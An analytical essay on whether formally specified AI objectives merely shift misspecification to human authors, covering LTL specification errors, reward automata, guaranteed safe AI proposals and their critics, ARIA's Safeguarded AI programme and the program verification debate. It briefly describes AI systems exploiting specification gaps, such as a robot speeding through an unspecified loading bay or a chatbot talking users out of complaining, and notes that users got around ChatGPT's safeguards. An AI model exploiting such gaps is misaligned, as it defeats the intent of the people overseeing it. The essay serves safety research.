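# Human authoring error as a bottleneck for formally specified AI objectives

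## Formal specifications and how they are used to direct AI systems

A formal specification states what a system must do or never do, in a language whose sentences have exact mathematical meanings. *Formal Specification*, a 2000 survey by van Lamsweerde, traces the idea to the late 1940s, when Alan Turing observed that programs are easier to reason about when programmers annotate them with claims about their state at particular points. Engineers have since written formal specifications for compilers, cryptographic libraries, aircraft software and small operating-system kernels, and have proved that the finished software meets them.

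AI researchers have also taken up formal specifications. A trained neural network has no readable design to inspect, so it is appealing to write the required behaviour as a formula and then train the system on it, restrict the system with it, or prove that the system obeys it. But people make mistakes when they write formulas. If a formula differs from what its author meant, any training, restriction or proof will be based on the mistaken version. How much these proposals reduce the problem of misspecified goals, rather than shifting it to whoever writes the specification, depends on how often such mistakes happen and whether anything reliably catches them.

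### From intent to behaviour

Van Lamsweerde defines a formal specification as the expression, in a formal language and at some level of abstraction, of a collection of properties that a system should satisfy. A language is formal if it has rules that determine which sentences are well formed, what they mean, and what can be inferred from them. The level of abstraction matters because every specification leaves things out on purpose. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, compares a specification to a map. Its example is the Rust programming language, whose compiler guarantees that a safe program will make no memory errors. This guarantee is useful, but it leaves open nearly everything else the program might do.

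The intent behind a system is what the people responsible for it want it to do and not do, whether or not anyone has written this down. An author turns part of this intent into a specification. Engineers or a training algorithm then produce a system that should meet the specification. The system's behavior is what it then does in the world.

Verification checks whether a system S, in an environment E, satisfies a specification, written as a property Φ. A positive result sometimes comes with a proof certificate, and a negative result usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates Φ. E is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, often called a world model in the AI literature, so a positive result applies to the real surroundings only as far as the description is accurate.

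Validation checks the specification against the intent. NASA's handbook entry *SWE-055* defines validation as confirming that the team is building the right system, and verification as confirming that it is building the system correctly. Its example is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost after a ground software file supplied English units to trajectory models that needed metric ones. According to the handbook, the English units followed the requirements, but the interface documentation called for metric. NASA concludes that validating the requirements could have exposed the mismatch.

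Better tools can only partly turn validation into verification. Engineers can check a detailed specification against a more general one, and that one against something more general still, but the most general specification must always be checked against requirements in ordinary language. "Specifications are never formal in the first place," as van Lamsweerde writes, because somebody has to work out what the properties are before formalising them. Someone must also interpret the terms in a formula, for example by deciding whether a badge reading or a shape on a camera makes "person in aisle" true. Van Lamsweerde points out that this decision has to be informal, since a formal definition would contain terms that also need interpreting.

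The intent may also be unsettled. Galois describes writing specifications with clients, asking whether the system should allow some behaviour, and hearing that the client has never thought about that situation. The finished formula will still either allow or forbid the behaviour. That result is hard to call an authoring error, meaning a difference between a specification and its author's intent that arises in the writing, because there was no intent for it to differ from. Any count of authoring errors will therefore be vague in such cases.

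### A warehouse robot with two rules

Most of the specifications discussed for robots and learning agents use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. The most common kind is linear temporal logic (LTL), which treats a run of the system as an endless sequence of moments. At each moment, simple statements such as "robot in aisle" are either true or false. The two main operators are G(x), "always", which means that x holds now and at every later moment, and F(x), "eventually", which means that x holds at least once, now or later. LTL also has X(x), which means that x holds at the next moment, and x U y, which means that y eventually holds and x holds until then.

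Take a robot that fetches goods through an aisle which people also use. Its owners want nobody hurt and orders filled promptly. An author writes two rules for it:

G(person in aisle → robot not in aisle)

G(order → F delivered)

The arrow means "if … then", so whenever a person is in the aisle, the robot is not, and whenever an order arrives, a delivery eventually follows.

The rules are simple, though not unusually so. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and found that 92 per cent were instances of a small set of patterns. The aisle rule fits their "universality" pattern (something holds throughout), and the order rule fits their "response" pattern (one event always follows another). Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*,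 derived 22 patterns for mobile robots from 245 requirements in the robotics literature. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) still builds its robot instructions from templates in these two catalogues.

The order rule is weaker than what the owners wanted because it has no deadline. A robot that delivers every parcel nine years late satisfies it, and no finite log of the robot's behaviour can show a violation, because the delivery might still come. This is an omission, meaning that the specification is too weak and permits behaviour that the owners meant to forbid. A second omission, easier to miss, is that forty orders followed by one delivery also satisfy the rule, since that delivery comes after each of the forty. Dwyer and colleagues warn users of the response pattern about this lack of one-to-one correspondence. The rule also holds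 trivially in a warehouse where no order ever registers, for example because someone has unplugged the scanner. Rozier, in *Specification* (2016), a paper on specifications for autonomous aircraft, uses a formula of the same shape to illustrate vacuity, where part of a formula makes no difference to whether the system passes.

The aisle rule has the opposite fault, over-constraint. It is too strong and forbids behaviour that the intent allows. Suppose a worker steps into an otherwise empty aisle when the robot is halfway down it. The robot has then broken the rule, whatever it does next. Stopping dead is still a violation, although the owners would probably want it, and so is standing switched off while a technician repairs it on the spot. The robot can be sure of keeping the rule only if it never enters the aisle, and then it cannot deliver anything. Rozier describes this condition as satisfiable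 but unrealizable. Both rules hold in runs where people happen to stay out of the way, but no controller can guarantee such a run when people walk where they like.

Omission and over-constraint often happen because authors misread the logic. Suppose an author drops the G and writes only "person in aisle → robot not in aisle", assuming that a rule applies all the time. In LTL, a formula without a temporal operator applies only to the first moment of the run, so the robot only has to obey the rule at the start of its shift. If the author instead keeps the G but writes "and" in place of "if … then", the formula requires a person to be in the aisle at every moment.

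Both slips come from real answers collected by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) for *Little Tricky Logic*. They tested students in an applied logic course and 29 researchers, most of them working in formal methods, all of whom had seen LTL before. The project began after two of the team attended a robot planning talk where the speaker made a mistake in introducing LTL that neither he nor the audience noticed. When translating English sentences into formulas, students got 47 per cent of their answers wrong in each of two survey rounds, and researchers got 28 per cent wrong. Error rates were lower for translating formulas into English, at 23 and 24 per cent for students and 15 per cent for researchers. The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out the G, which happened at least once on every writing question.

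These rates need careful interpretation. The researchers wrote only 58 formulas in total, the participants were answering a survey rather than building anything, and students were told to check the syntax of their formulas but not the meaning. Some of the answers marked wrong were also reasonable readings of loose English. For "Blue will turn on", some students wrote a formula that required the blue light to be off first, which the examiners had not intended but which is arguably what the words mean. On the other hand, the sentences were far shorter than real requirements, which may have made them easier to formalize.

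Menghi and colleagues show how an ambiguous requirement and a mistake in formalizing it can combine. "The robot shall visit the kitchen and the office" leaves open whether the order matters. If the kitchen must come first, an expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F(office)), where ∧ means "and". This says that the robot is eventually in the kitchen, and eventually after that in the office. A robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this formula, though the error is easy to miss. Adding the clause (not office) U kitchen fixes it by keeping the robot out of the office until it has been to the kitchen.

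Requirements quickly become harder to read in LTL as they get longer. Dwyer and colleagues give the example of an elevator that may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. Most people understand that requirement at once in English, but in LTL it takes five "until" operators, each nested inside the one before, and few readers could tell by looking whether the formula allows two arrivals or three.

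The same difficulty arises in specifications that don't involve time. Suppose a specification for a program that sorts lists of numbers requires only that, for every input, the output is in increasing order. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The author forgot to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input. F*'s *Case Study*, a tutorial on proving quicksort correct, starts from a stronger version in which the output must also contain exactly the same members as the input, and notes that even this is a bit weak when elements repeat. Given 3, 3, 1, a program could return 1, 3 and still satisfy it. The formula needs a second correction even though there is no doubt about what sorting is meant to do.

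### Goals, constraints and proof targets

A formula can direct an AI system by serving as its goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and the standard methods assume that the reward depends only on the present situation and action. Temporal formulas do not fit this assumption because they can also depend on earlier events. For example, a delivery may count only if an order came before it. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) describes a further difficulty. The formula yields a single yes or no for a whole run, so an agent that starts out knowing nothing may go a very long time without any reward.

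The usual remedy is to translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that processes the run step by step and keeps track of only as much of the past as the formula needs. The warehouse robot needs three states: nothing outstanding, order outstanding, and rule broken. An order moves the machine from the first state to the second, and a delivery moves it back. If the robot and a person are ever in the aisle together, the machine moves to "rule broken" and stays there. The designers then give the agent the automaton's state along with the robot's position. *Do It for HER* (2026), a paper on rewards written in temporal logic, explains that this combined state holds all the history that matters, so ordinary learning methods work again. The designers can reward the agent for progress through the automaton, here for each delivery that clears an outstanding order,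 and give no reward once the rule is broken.

The author's mistakes become part of the reward. The three-state machine cannot count, so the agent cannot distinguish forty outstanding orders from one, and one delivery clears them all. The specification also lacks a deadline, but most reinforcement learning gives less weight to later rewards, so the trained robot may well hurry anyway. Its owners could watch it for months without suspecting that the specification doesn't require it to hurry.

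Specialists can also write formulas that don't match their prose descriptions or rewards. Brozovich and colleagues illustrate their method with the formula F(A ∧ X F(B ∧ X F(C))) ∧ G(not D), which they describe as requiring an agent to loop through A, B and C in sequence while avoiding the dangerous state D. The formula actually requires only one pass through A, B and C, after which the agent may stop. The looping comes from a restart step in the automaton and a reward for each completed round. This mismatch causes no problems in their experiments, but someone who gave the formula alone to a different tool would get a robot that behaves differently.

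Building the automaton also takes computation, which in the worst case grows double-exponentially with the number of simple statements in the formula. No finite automaton can represent a task that needs an unlimited counter. Brozovich and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict whether a run in progress will go on to satisfy the specification, and give the agent that network's internal features in place of the automaton's state. This removes a computational obstacle but doesn't address authoring errors, because the predictor's training labels still come from checking runs against the specification as written.

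A formula can instead serve as a constraint on an agent that has some other goal. The warehouse might train its robot to maximise parcels per hour and use the aisle rule only to block actions that would break it, or to stop the robot when a monitor detects a violation. Rozier describes similar monitors, generated from formal specifications, that check the health of uncrewed aircraft in flight. A constraint can be much shorter than a full statement of what the robot is for, which is the main attraction of keeping specifications narrow. However, the agent's other goal pushes it to exploit any gap in the constraint. If the rule covers the aisle but the author forgot the loading bay, a robot that gains time by speeding through the loading bay will learn to do so.

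The remaining use of a formula is as the target of a safety proof. The formula is the Φ in the verifier's question, and the aim is to establish "yes" before anyone switches the system on. Guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, relies on formulas in this way. Rozier describes this dependence as "garbage in, garbage out", but a verifier can expose an over-constrained specification and still pass an under-constrained one. If it checks whether the warehouse robot obeys both rules when people can enter the aisle at any time, it will return a counterexample in which a worker steps in while the robot is there, and someone will review the rule. Once the aisle rule is sensibly repaired, the verifier can answer "yes" for a robot that makes one delivery a year.

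## The argument that provable safety moves the error to the author

Two proposals would require a verifier's approval before powerful AI systems could act in the world. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published the first, "provably safe systems", in 2023. Both also contributed to the second, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a 17-author paper that describes a wider family of approaches. It argues that testing cannot give enough confidence in highly capable systems, and that above some level of risk developers should have to show a quantitative guarantee of safety. Some critics accept that such guarantees may be possible but object that they only shift the problem of misspecified goals to whoever writes the specification.

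### The two proposals

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, starts with hardware, because attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips they run on. Engineers would first build simple devices, such as sensors, memory and microprocessors, each with a proof from physics that it meets its specification and a protocol that reveals tampering. They would then combine these devices into larger systems and build each system's proof from the proofs for its parts. Where possible, they would also replace neural networks with ordinary software that a prover can check. Early products might include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area.

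AI would do much of the work of writing this software and finding the proofs. People would not need to understand either, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. But they would still have to read the specification to know what had been proved.

Guaranteed safe AI has the same structure but allows weaker components. Its world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. Its safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society decide the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation. The verifier then provides a guarantee, which can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, an upper limit on the probability that it fails to, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the verifier gets more computing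 time.

The world model will contain mistakes, but the guarantee can allow for them. Suppose a system provably meets its specification over n steps of the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand and n is a thousand, this bound is about 90 per cent. The calculation has no term for a mistake in the specification, so if the author wrote the wrong formula, the bound applies to satisfying that formula and not the one the author intended.

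Dalrymple and colleagues allow for doubt about the specification by verifying the system against several specifications, or against a probability distribution over them. This helps when at least one specification forbids the dangerous behaviour and the verifier requires the system to satisfy it, but not when every specification leaves that behaviour out. If none of the warehouse robot's possible specifications mentions the loading bay, the robot can satisfy all of them and still run someone over there.

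### What the proposal concedes about specifications

The difficulty of specification is part of the case for guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues begin their list of reasons to fear advanced AI with the gap people tend to leave between what they specify and what they intend, which researchers have already observed in existing systems. They then grade ways of obtaining a safety specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would give if developers carried it out successfully.

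| Level | Form of the specification | Where its content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody |
| 1 | None; human judges evaluate the system | The judges' opinions |
| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | Human authors and the AI's reading of them |
| 3 | Formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | Human authors |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states | The logic's authors and the networks' training |
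| 5 | Formulas made of many parts | AI, with humans auditing every part |
| 6 | Formulas for comprehensive properties that take great effort to express | Human authors |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | Left open |

The ranking compares specifications by the safety they would provide "if successful". A comprehensive hand-written specification (level 6) ranks above a limited one (level 3) because it would rule out more harm. But it is also longer and harder to write, so its authors have more chances to make a mistake. If the ranking were based on the safety developers could expect from ordinary, fallible authors, level 3 might rank above level 6.

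Dalrymple and colleagues say that control engineers routinely write safety specifications, such as that a robot must avoid collisions or that a drone must stay within a safe region. Specifications get harder to write as systems move into open-ended settings, and their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases, so the intent itself is unsettled there.

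A developer might settle for a proxy for harm, something that usually accompanies it and is easier to measure, such as user complaints. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxies tend to become poor measures of their targets once a system optimises for them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. For example, a chatbot trained to minimise complaints could learn to talk people out of complaining. The researchers conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable, especially for a system that is good at planning. This is a problem for their proposal, which is intended for such systems.

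Their eight worked examples show how much formalising remains to be done. In one, an AI translates a program from C into Rust, and the specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain kinds of security flaw. An author can state the main requirement briefly because the old program already defines the behaviour in detail, including any bugs. Two other examples are a household robot that must carry out diverse tasks and ensure "no harm comes to humans", and an AI that must keep the climate stable and the ecosystem healthy. The requirements in the last two are statements of intent in English, which someone would still have to turn into formulas.

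Replacing old, insecure software with verified versions falls somewhere in between. The specification is what the old code was intended to do, which an AI tool would infer from the code, but code shows only what a program does. If an old payroll program rounds every payment down, the tool cannot determine from the code whether the company wanted that. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore have the tool work out the specification with the people who have a stake in the software, and those people could forget or misunderstand what it was for.

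### Five premises

The objection to these proposals can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. A guarantee of safety holds only relative to the specification.
2. People make mistakes when they write specifications.
3. Mistakes become more numerous as a specification grows, and an adequate specification for a capable, general AI system is large.
4. A capable optimiser finds and uses the gaps that these mistakes leave.
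5. The available checks do not remove enough of the mistakes.

If all five are true, a system can have a valid proof of safety and still be likely to do something its owners meant to forbid. The cause would be an error by the specification's author, so better provers would not help.

Premise 1 is a point of logic, and Dalrymple and colleagues build it into their definition of a guaranteed safe system. The other four are empirical. Few people dispute premise 2, that people make mistakes in specifications, and even the researchers in Greenman and colleagues' survey made them. But premise 2 alone gives the critics little support, because people also make mistakes in computer programs, tax returns and bridge designs, and societies cope with most of these.

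Premise 3 combines two claims that need separate evidence: that longer specifications contain more mistakes, and that an adequate specification has to be long. The first is plausible, since even a small chance of error on each line adds up over many lines. The second depends on what the specification is for. Nobody can write down everything people value in a few pages, but a specification that a machine never makes smallpox is much shorter.

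Premise 4 concerns omissions. Over-constraint usually makes a system less useful and is less likely to make it dangerous, although an emergency vehicle that may never cross a red light is an exception. An omission does little damage if the system has no reason to do what the omission allows. The premise is most plausible for a system that searches widely and gains something from the omission, like the warehouse robot that saves time by speeding through the loading bay.

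The word "enough" in premise 5 makes it partly a judgement about stakes. A review that finds 90 per cent of the mistakes in a parcel robot's rules may be excellent, but the same rate would be alarming if the remaining 10 per cent included a way for an AI system to order a pathogen. Evidence can establish what share of mistakes a review finds, but people still have to decide how many missed mistakes they can tolerate.

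### The critics

No critic among those discussed here puts all five premises together. Rozier comes closest on authorship, though she wrote in 2016, before either proposal, and she strongly supports formal methods. She complains that people are still slow to prepare the inputs that machines can now check well. On one design for automated air traffic control, her team spent over 100 person-hours preparing the inputs, and the checking took less than 10 hours of computer time. A later study of a more complex version took over 1,000 person-hours to prepare, and the computer then ran 1,620 checks averaging about five minutes each, or roughly 135 hours in all. The inputs included a model of the system as well as the specification, so only part of the preparation time went into the specification. The hours also don't measure error, because a long time spent writing a specification could reflect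 unusual care or unusual confusion.

Engineers may be able to avoid building the system model by hand. In synthesis, an algorithm constructs a design that satisfies the formula, so nobody has to check the design afterwards. Rozier thinks this could eventually remove half of the bottleneck. The other half is the formula, which synthesis needs as much as verification does. A mistake in the formula would also have a more direct effect, since the algorithm would build it into the design.

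Rozier also gives some support to premise 5. She cites estimates from aerospace engineering that about 70 per cent of faults enter a system in the early design phases, while engineers find only 3.5 per cent before integration and testing. Removing a fault at the end can cost 300 to 1,000 times as much as removing it early. The figures cover design faults of all kinds, so they do not give an error rate for specifications, but they suggest that early mistakes tend to stay hidden for a long time.

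Her remedy is to test specifications automatically before using them. A tool can check whether any run satisfies a formula, whether any run violates it, and whether any run satisfies all the formulas together. If no run satisfies a formula, no system can meet it, and if no run violates it, every system meets it. These tests take little effort and are worth running, but the warehouse robot's order rule passes all of them. A robot that delivers promptly satisfies the rule, a robot that never delivers violates it, and the rule is compatible with the aisle rule. The tests miss the absent deadline because they compare formulas with one another and with the logic, but not with what the owners wanted.

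Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects mainly to the world model. He argues that formal verification works by deduction from a complete set of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like one. Even an author who wrote exactly the right specification would face this problem, because the proof would concern a simplified world in which the dangerous event might not be possible.

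The argument takes its name from a phrase in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains the software testing tool Hypothesis. He tells proponents of guaranteed safe AI that "you've just moved it around a bit". He then says they must now convince him that the world model matches reality and that the verification is sound, but he does not mention the specification's author at that point. It is reasonable to extend his remark to authors, but the evidence for that extension has to come from elsewhere.

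Hatfield-Dodds would rather have people do threat modelling directly, by listing what they are worried about and asking why it would or would not happen. He also describes his own tool as a way to skip the specification, since programmers write down properties that should always hold and the tool searches for inputs that break them. Both methods still depend on what the author remembers to include. A threat model can omit a threat, and a programmer can forget to say that a sorted list must keep all its members. Neither method produces a certificate, though, so people may be less inclined to trust the result too much.

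### The replies and the premises they deny

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, or at least a formal statement of what the developers are optimising for. This point is consistent with all five premises, but implies that they don't count against provable safety in particular. It works well against someone who trains agents on hand-written rewards, because that person can make the same mistakes and has no proof at the end. It works less well against Hatfield-Dodds, who is asking where limited effort should go. Provable safety could also compare badly with other approaches if people treated a certified system as safe and dropped precautions they would otherwise have kept.

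Another reply is that outsiders and regulators can read an explicit specification, argue about it and challenge its assumptions, which they cannot do with a goal that exists only in a network's weights. This partly denies premise 5, and I think it is the most important reply, because it explains how moving an error could be worthwhile. A mistake in ten pages of logic ought to be easier to find than one spread over billions of numbers. However, Dalrymple and colleagues give no figures for how many mistakes such an audit would find. Auditors also have to understand what they read, and the researchers who took part in Greenman and colleagues' study misread 15 per cent of formulas that were much shorter than any serious safety specification.

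Defenders can also deny the second half of premise 3, that an adequate specification must be large. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest conservative specifications, which reduce omissions by forbidding more than safety requires. They also note that a property of a whole system can be easier to formalise than a property of its parts. An engineer may be able to define a collision between a car and a pedestrian without being able to define what a pedestrian looks like in the car's camera images.

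DNA synthesis shows how much the choice of specification matters. Hatfield-Dodds understands Tegmark and Omohundro to want machines that verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans, which he says would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a much easier task, a synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, but in one of their worked examples an AI must bound the risk of harmful applications for any given sequence, which is close to what Hatfield-Dodds criticises. A machine that made only sequences on an approved list would need no biology in its proof, since the biology would go into compiling the list. If the compilers approved a dangerous sequence, the machine would make it and the proof would remain valid. This would still be an authoring error, but biologists could check the list one entry at a time.

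Part of the design of guaranteed safe AI addresses premise 4. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. A system can completely satisfy "keep the temperature below 50 degrees", but not "make as much money as possible". This requirement removes one source of optimization pressure on the specification, but not the pressure from any other task the system has. Monitors with backup controllers and approvals that expire after a fixed period offer further protection. But a monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong will not trigger for harmful actions that the model predicted and the specification allowed.

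One can also accept the whole argument and still want the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues present their approach as one part of a portfolio, and argue that it may be necessary because the alternatives are so weak. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison somewhat overstates the case for formal methods, because the main thing people want from a bridge is easy to state. Still, someone who claims only that proof is necessary can concede that authors will make dangerous mistakes, and reply that a system without a proof would have those mistakes and others.

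Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with the specifications by suggesting them, criticising them, and finding cases where two candidates give different results. If this worked well enough, it would undermine premises 2 and 5. They made the prediction in 2024, and a British government programme has since made such help a research objective.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched under David Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists its backing as £59 million. ARIA originally planned, in early 2024, to show that advanced AI could do economically useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would persuade others to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers", which would check an AI's output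 before it could take effect.

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected nobody. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA would instead build a broader set of tools for those models to use. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

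ARIA then dropped a planned call for projects in physical settings such as energy and transport, and shifted its applications work towards cybersecurity. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, one of his co-authors on guaranteed safe AI, took over as director. In her May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that £18 million once intended for training specialised models has gone to tools. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

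Dalrymple and Ammann attribute the change to the speed of AI progress, the urgency of cyber threats and the poor prospects for agreement, not to the difficulty of writing the specifications. But the change takes the programme into a field where formal methods have a record of success. Ammann cites a US military programme whose verified software, including a small operating-system kernel called seL4, withstood teams of attackers even when it was running on a helicopter. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be weaker evidence about premise 3 than success with household robots or medical advice.

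Ammann largely agrees with the critics about the role of specifications. As AI takes over the search for proofs, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people need to understand and audit these carefully. She expects teams of humans and AI systems to develop the specifications together, moving between informal intentions and formal statements, while other tools help the people affected work out what they want. Humans would then audit the result, using software that points out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The aim is to let a small human team direct and check the work of a much larger group of AI agents.

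The plan accepts premise 1 and treats premise 5 as an engineering problem. If AI drafts most of the formulas, the number of surviving mistakes will depend less on how well people write logic and more on whether they notice what is wrong or missing in a draft. They will also rely on AI to catch some of these problems. Ammann wants a process in which nobody has to trust the AI blindly, but she lists how much it can help as an open question, because that depends on how reliable and well aligned the models turn out to be.

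## What a proof leaves unproved: the program verification dispute

Computer scientists were arguing about how much a proof depends on its specification long before Ammann wrote that trust concentrates there. From the late 1970s they disputed whether anyone could, or should, prove ordinary programs correct. A proof of correctness covers the link between specification and program, and treats the program as a mathematical object. It does not cover the link from intent to specification or the link from the program to the machine that runs it. The critics attacked different links, so better proof technology has answered some of their objections but not others.

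### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program verification would fail because its supporters misunderstood how mathematicians come to believe theorems. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and submits it to a journal. Confidence in the theorem grows as readers who find the proof convincing restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs. The written proof alone gives much less assurance. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before another mathematician found a fatal flaw. More recently, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find the other's mistake. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group's proof supported the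 Americans.

Proofs about programs get no such treatment. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". Nobody would read those lines, retell them to a colleague or borrow an idea from them, so the programmer would have to take the result on faith. They also doubted that anyone could build such a verifier, and predicted that for a real program the message would never be "VERIFIED". At the time, nobody had verified a working system.

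The usual reply, which Tegmark and Omohundro rely on, is that a small program can check the proof, so people need to inspect only that program and the statement it has checked. The length of the proof hardly matters. According to Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, OpenAI took 17 hours to verify the proof from a 166-page mathematics paper in the proof checker Lean. A checker would also have helped the topologists, because at most one proof could have passed if both groups had correctly formalised their claims about the same object.

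The prediction about real programs has failed too. The developers of seL4, the operating-system kernel that Ammann cites, have verified all its functions, and Lipton's *A Polemical Overreach* (2019) quotes a colleague's observation that hardware designers now use verification widely. De Millo and colleagues had pointed to results showing that some simple statements have impossibly long formal proofs. Those results are correct but concern the worst cases, and engineers can design a kernel to be easier to verify.

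### From the requirement to the formula

De Millo and colleagues also raised a briefer objection that has held up better. They pointed out, as van Lamsweerde did two decades later, that somebody must take an informal step to get from the requirement to anything formal. They thought this was self-evident and were dismayed to learn it was controversial.

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) gives a small example of how that step goes wrong. A programmer who wants to factor numbers writes this specification: given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer then writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. It will always return 1 and the original number, and the proof is still valid. The programmer adds that neither A nor B may be 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 satisfies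 the new version.

The obvious next repair is to require both numbers to be greater than 1. But then a prime such as 13 has no acceptable answer, so no program can meet the specification for every input. Two omissions have led to an over-constraint, even though the specification is one line long and its author knows exactly what factoring is.

Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to describe such proofs as proofs of correctness. He preferred the term "relative consistency", because they show that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. When the two disagree, either one may be wrong. Smith says specifications tend to be complex and as prone to bugs as programs, so people usually adjust both until they match. He still thought attempting a proof was useful because it forces people to spell out their assumptions and often exposes mistakes.

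De Millo and colleagues argue that agreement between a program and its specification is informative only if people derived the two independently. Suppose a company's payroll program rounds every payment down, a proof against the specification fails, and an engineer changes the specification to match the code. The proof now succeeds, but the staff are still underpaid. They don't want engineers to stop revising specifications, which they say would be far worse, but they argue that each revision made to make a proof succeed weakens the proof as evidence about what anyone wanted.

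They also doubted that success with textbook algorithms would carry over to working systems. The specification of a sorting algorithm is short and can stay the same for decades, but specifications of real systems are often about as large as the systems themselves, and they change daily. The French national railway's payroll, for instance, needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and one for going downhill.

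### From the program to the world

In *Program Verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argues that supporters of verification confuse algorithms with programs. People can prove theorems about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and no theorem can guarantee what a physical process will do. If a chip overheats, a program with a flawless proof can print the wrong answer. Fetzer concludes that verification cannot, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform.

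Fetzer's article provoked angry replies. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that published it, objected that he had misrepresented the field's goals and that verification was never supposed to provide an absolute guarantee. This somewhat understates what the field had claimed. *Mathematical checking of programs* (1986), a post to an online forum about computer risks, quotes Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, as calling mathematical proof "technically, a completely reliable method of ensuring the correctness of programs", though he then qualified the claim. Leslie Lamport, who had answered De Millo and colleagues in a *Letter to the Editor*, later complained that they had treated the most naive supporters of verification as typical, but admitted that there were quite a few of them.

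Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, points out that Fetzer's reasoning would count equally against physics. Physicists prove theorems about mathematical models and use them to land people on the moon, although no theorem can guarantee that the real world will match the models. Paulson thinks the argument works only against someone who wants verification to replace testing altogether, and seL4's developers do not. They still test the kernel's speed, its unverified configurations, the code whose behaviour the proof assumes, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended, which helps validate the specification.

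Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives an even shorter answer to Fetzer, using a specification that is true whatever happens. Every program satisfies it, including one running on a real computer that is overheating, and the proof takes one step. The example shows that verifying a physical system is possible, but also that a valid proof can be worth very little. For instance, the warehouse robot would pass the same check if its owners had written no rules.

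Smith's worry about the world applies even when the hardware works. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Officers decided that an attack was very unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. The computers had worked as designed, but their designers had not accounted for radar reflections from the moon.

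According to Smith, a proof of correctness would probably not have helped. Programmers write both the program and the specification in terms of a model, a picture of the world that leaves most things out. Logicians have a precise theory of how formal descriptions relate to models, but Smith says nobody has a theory of how models relate to the world. Simulations don't solve this problem, because programmers build them from models too. Dickson makes a closely related objection to the world models in guaranteed safe AI.

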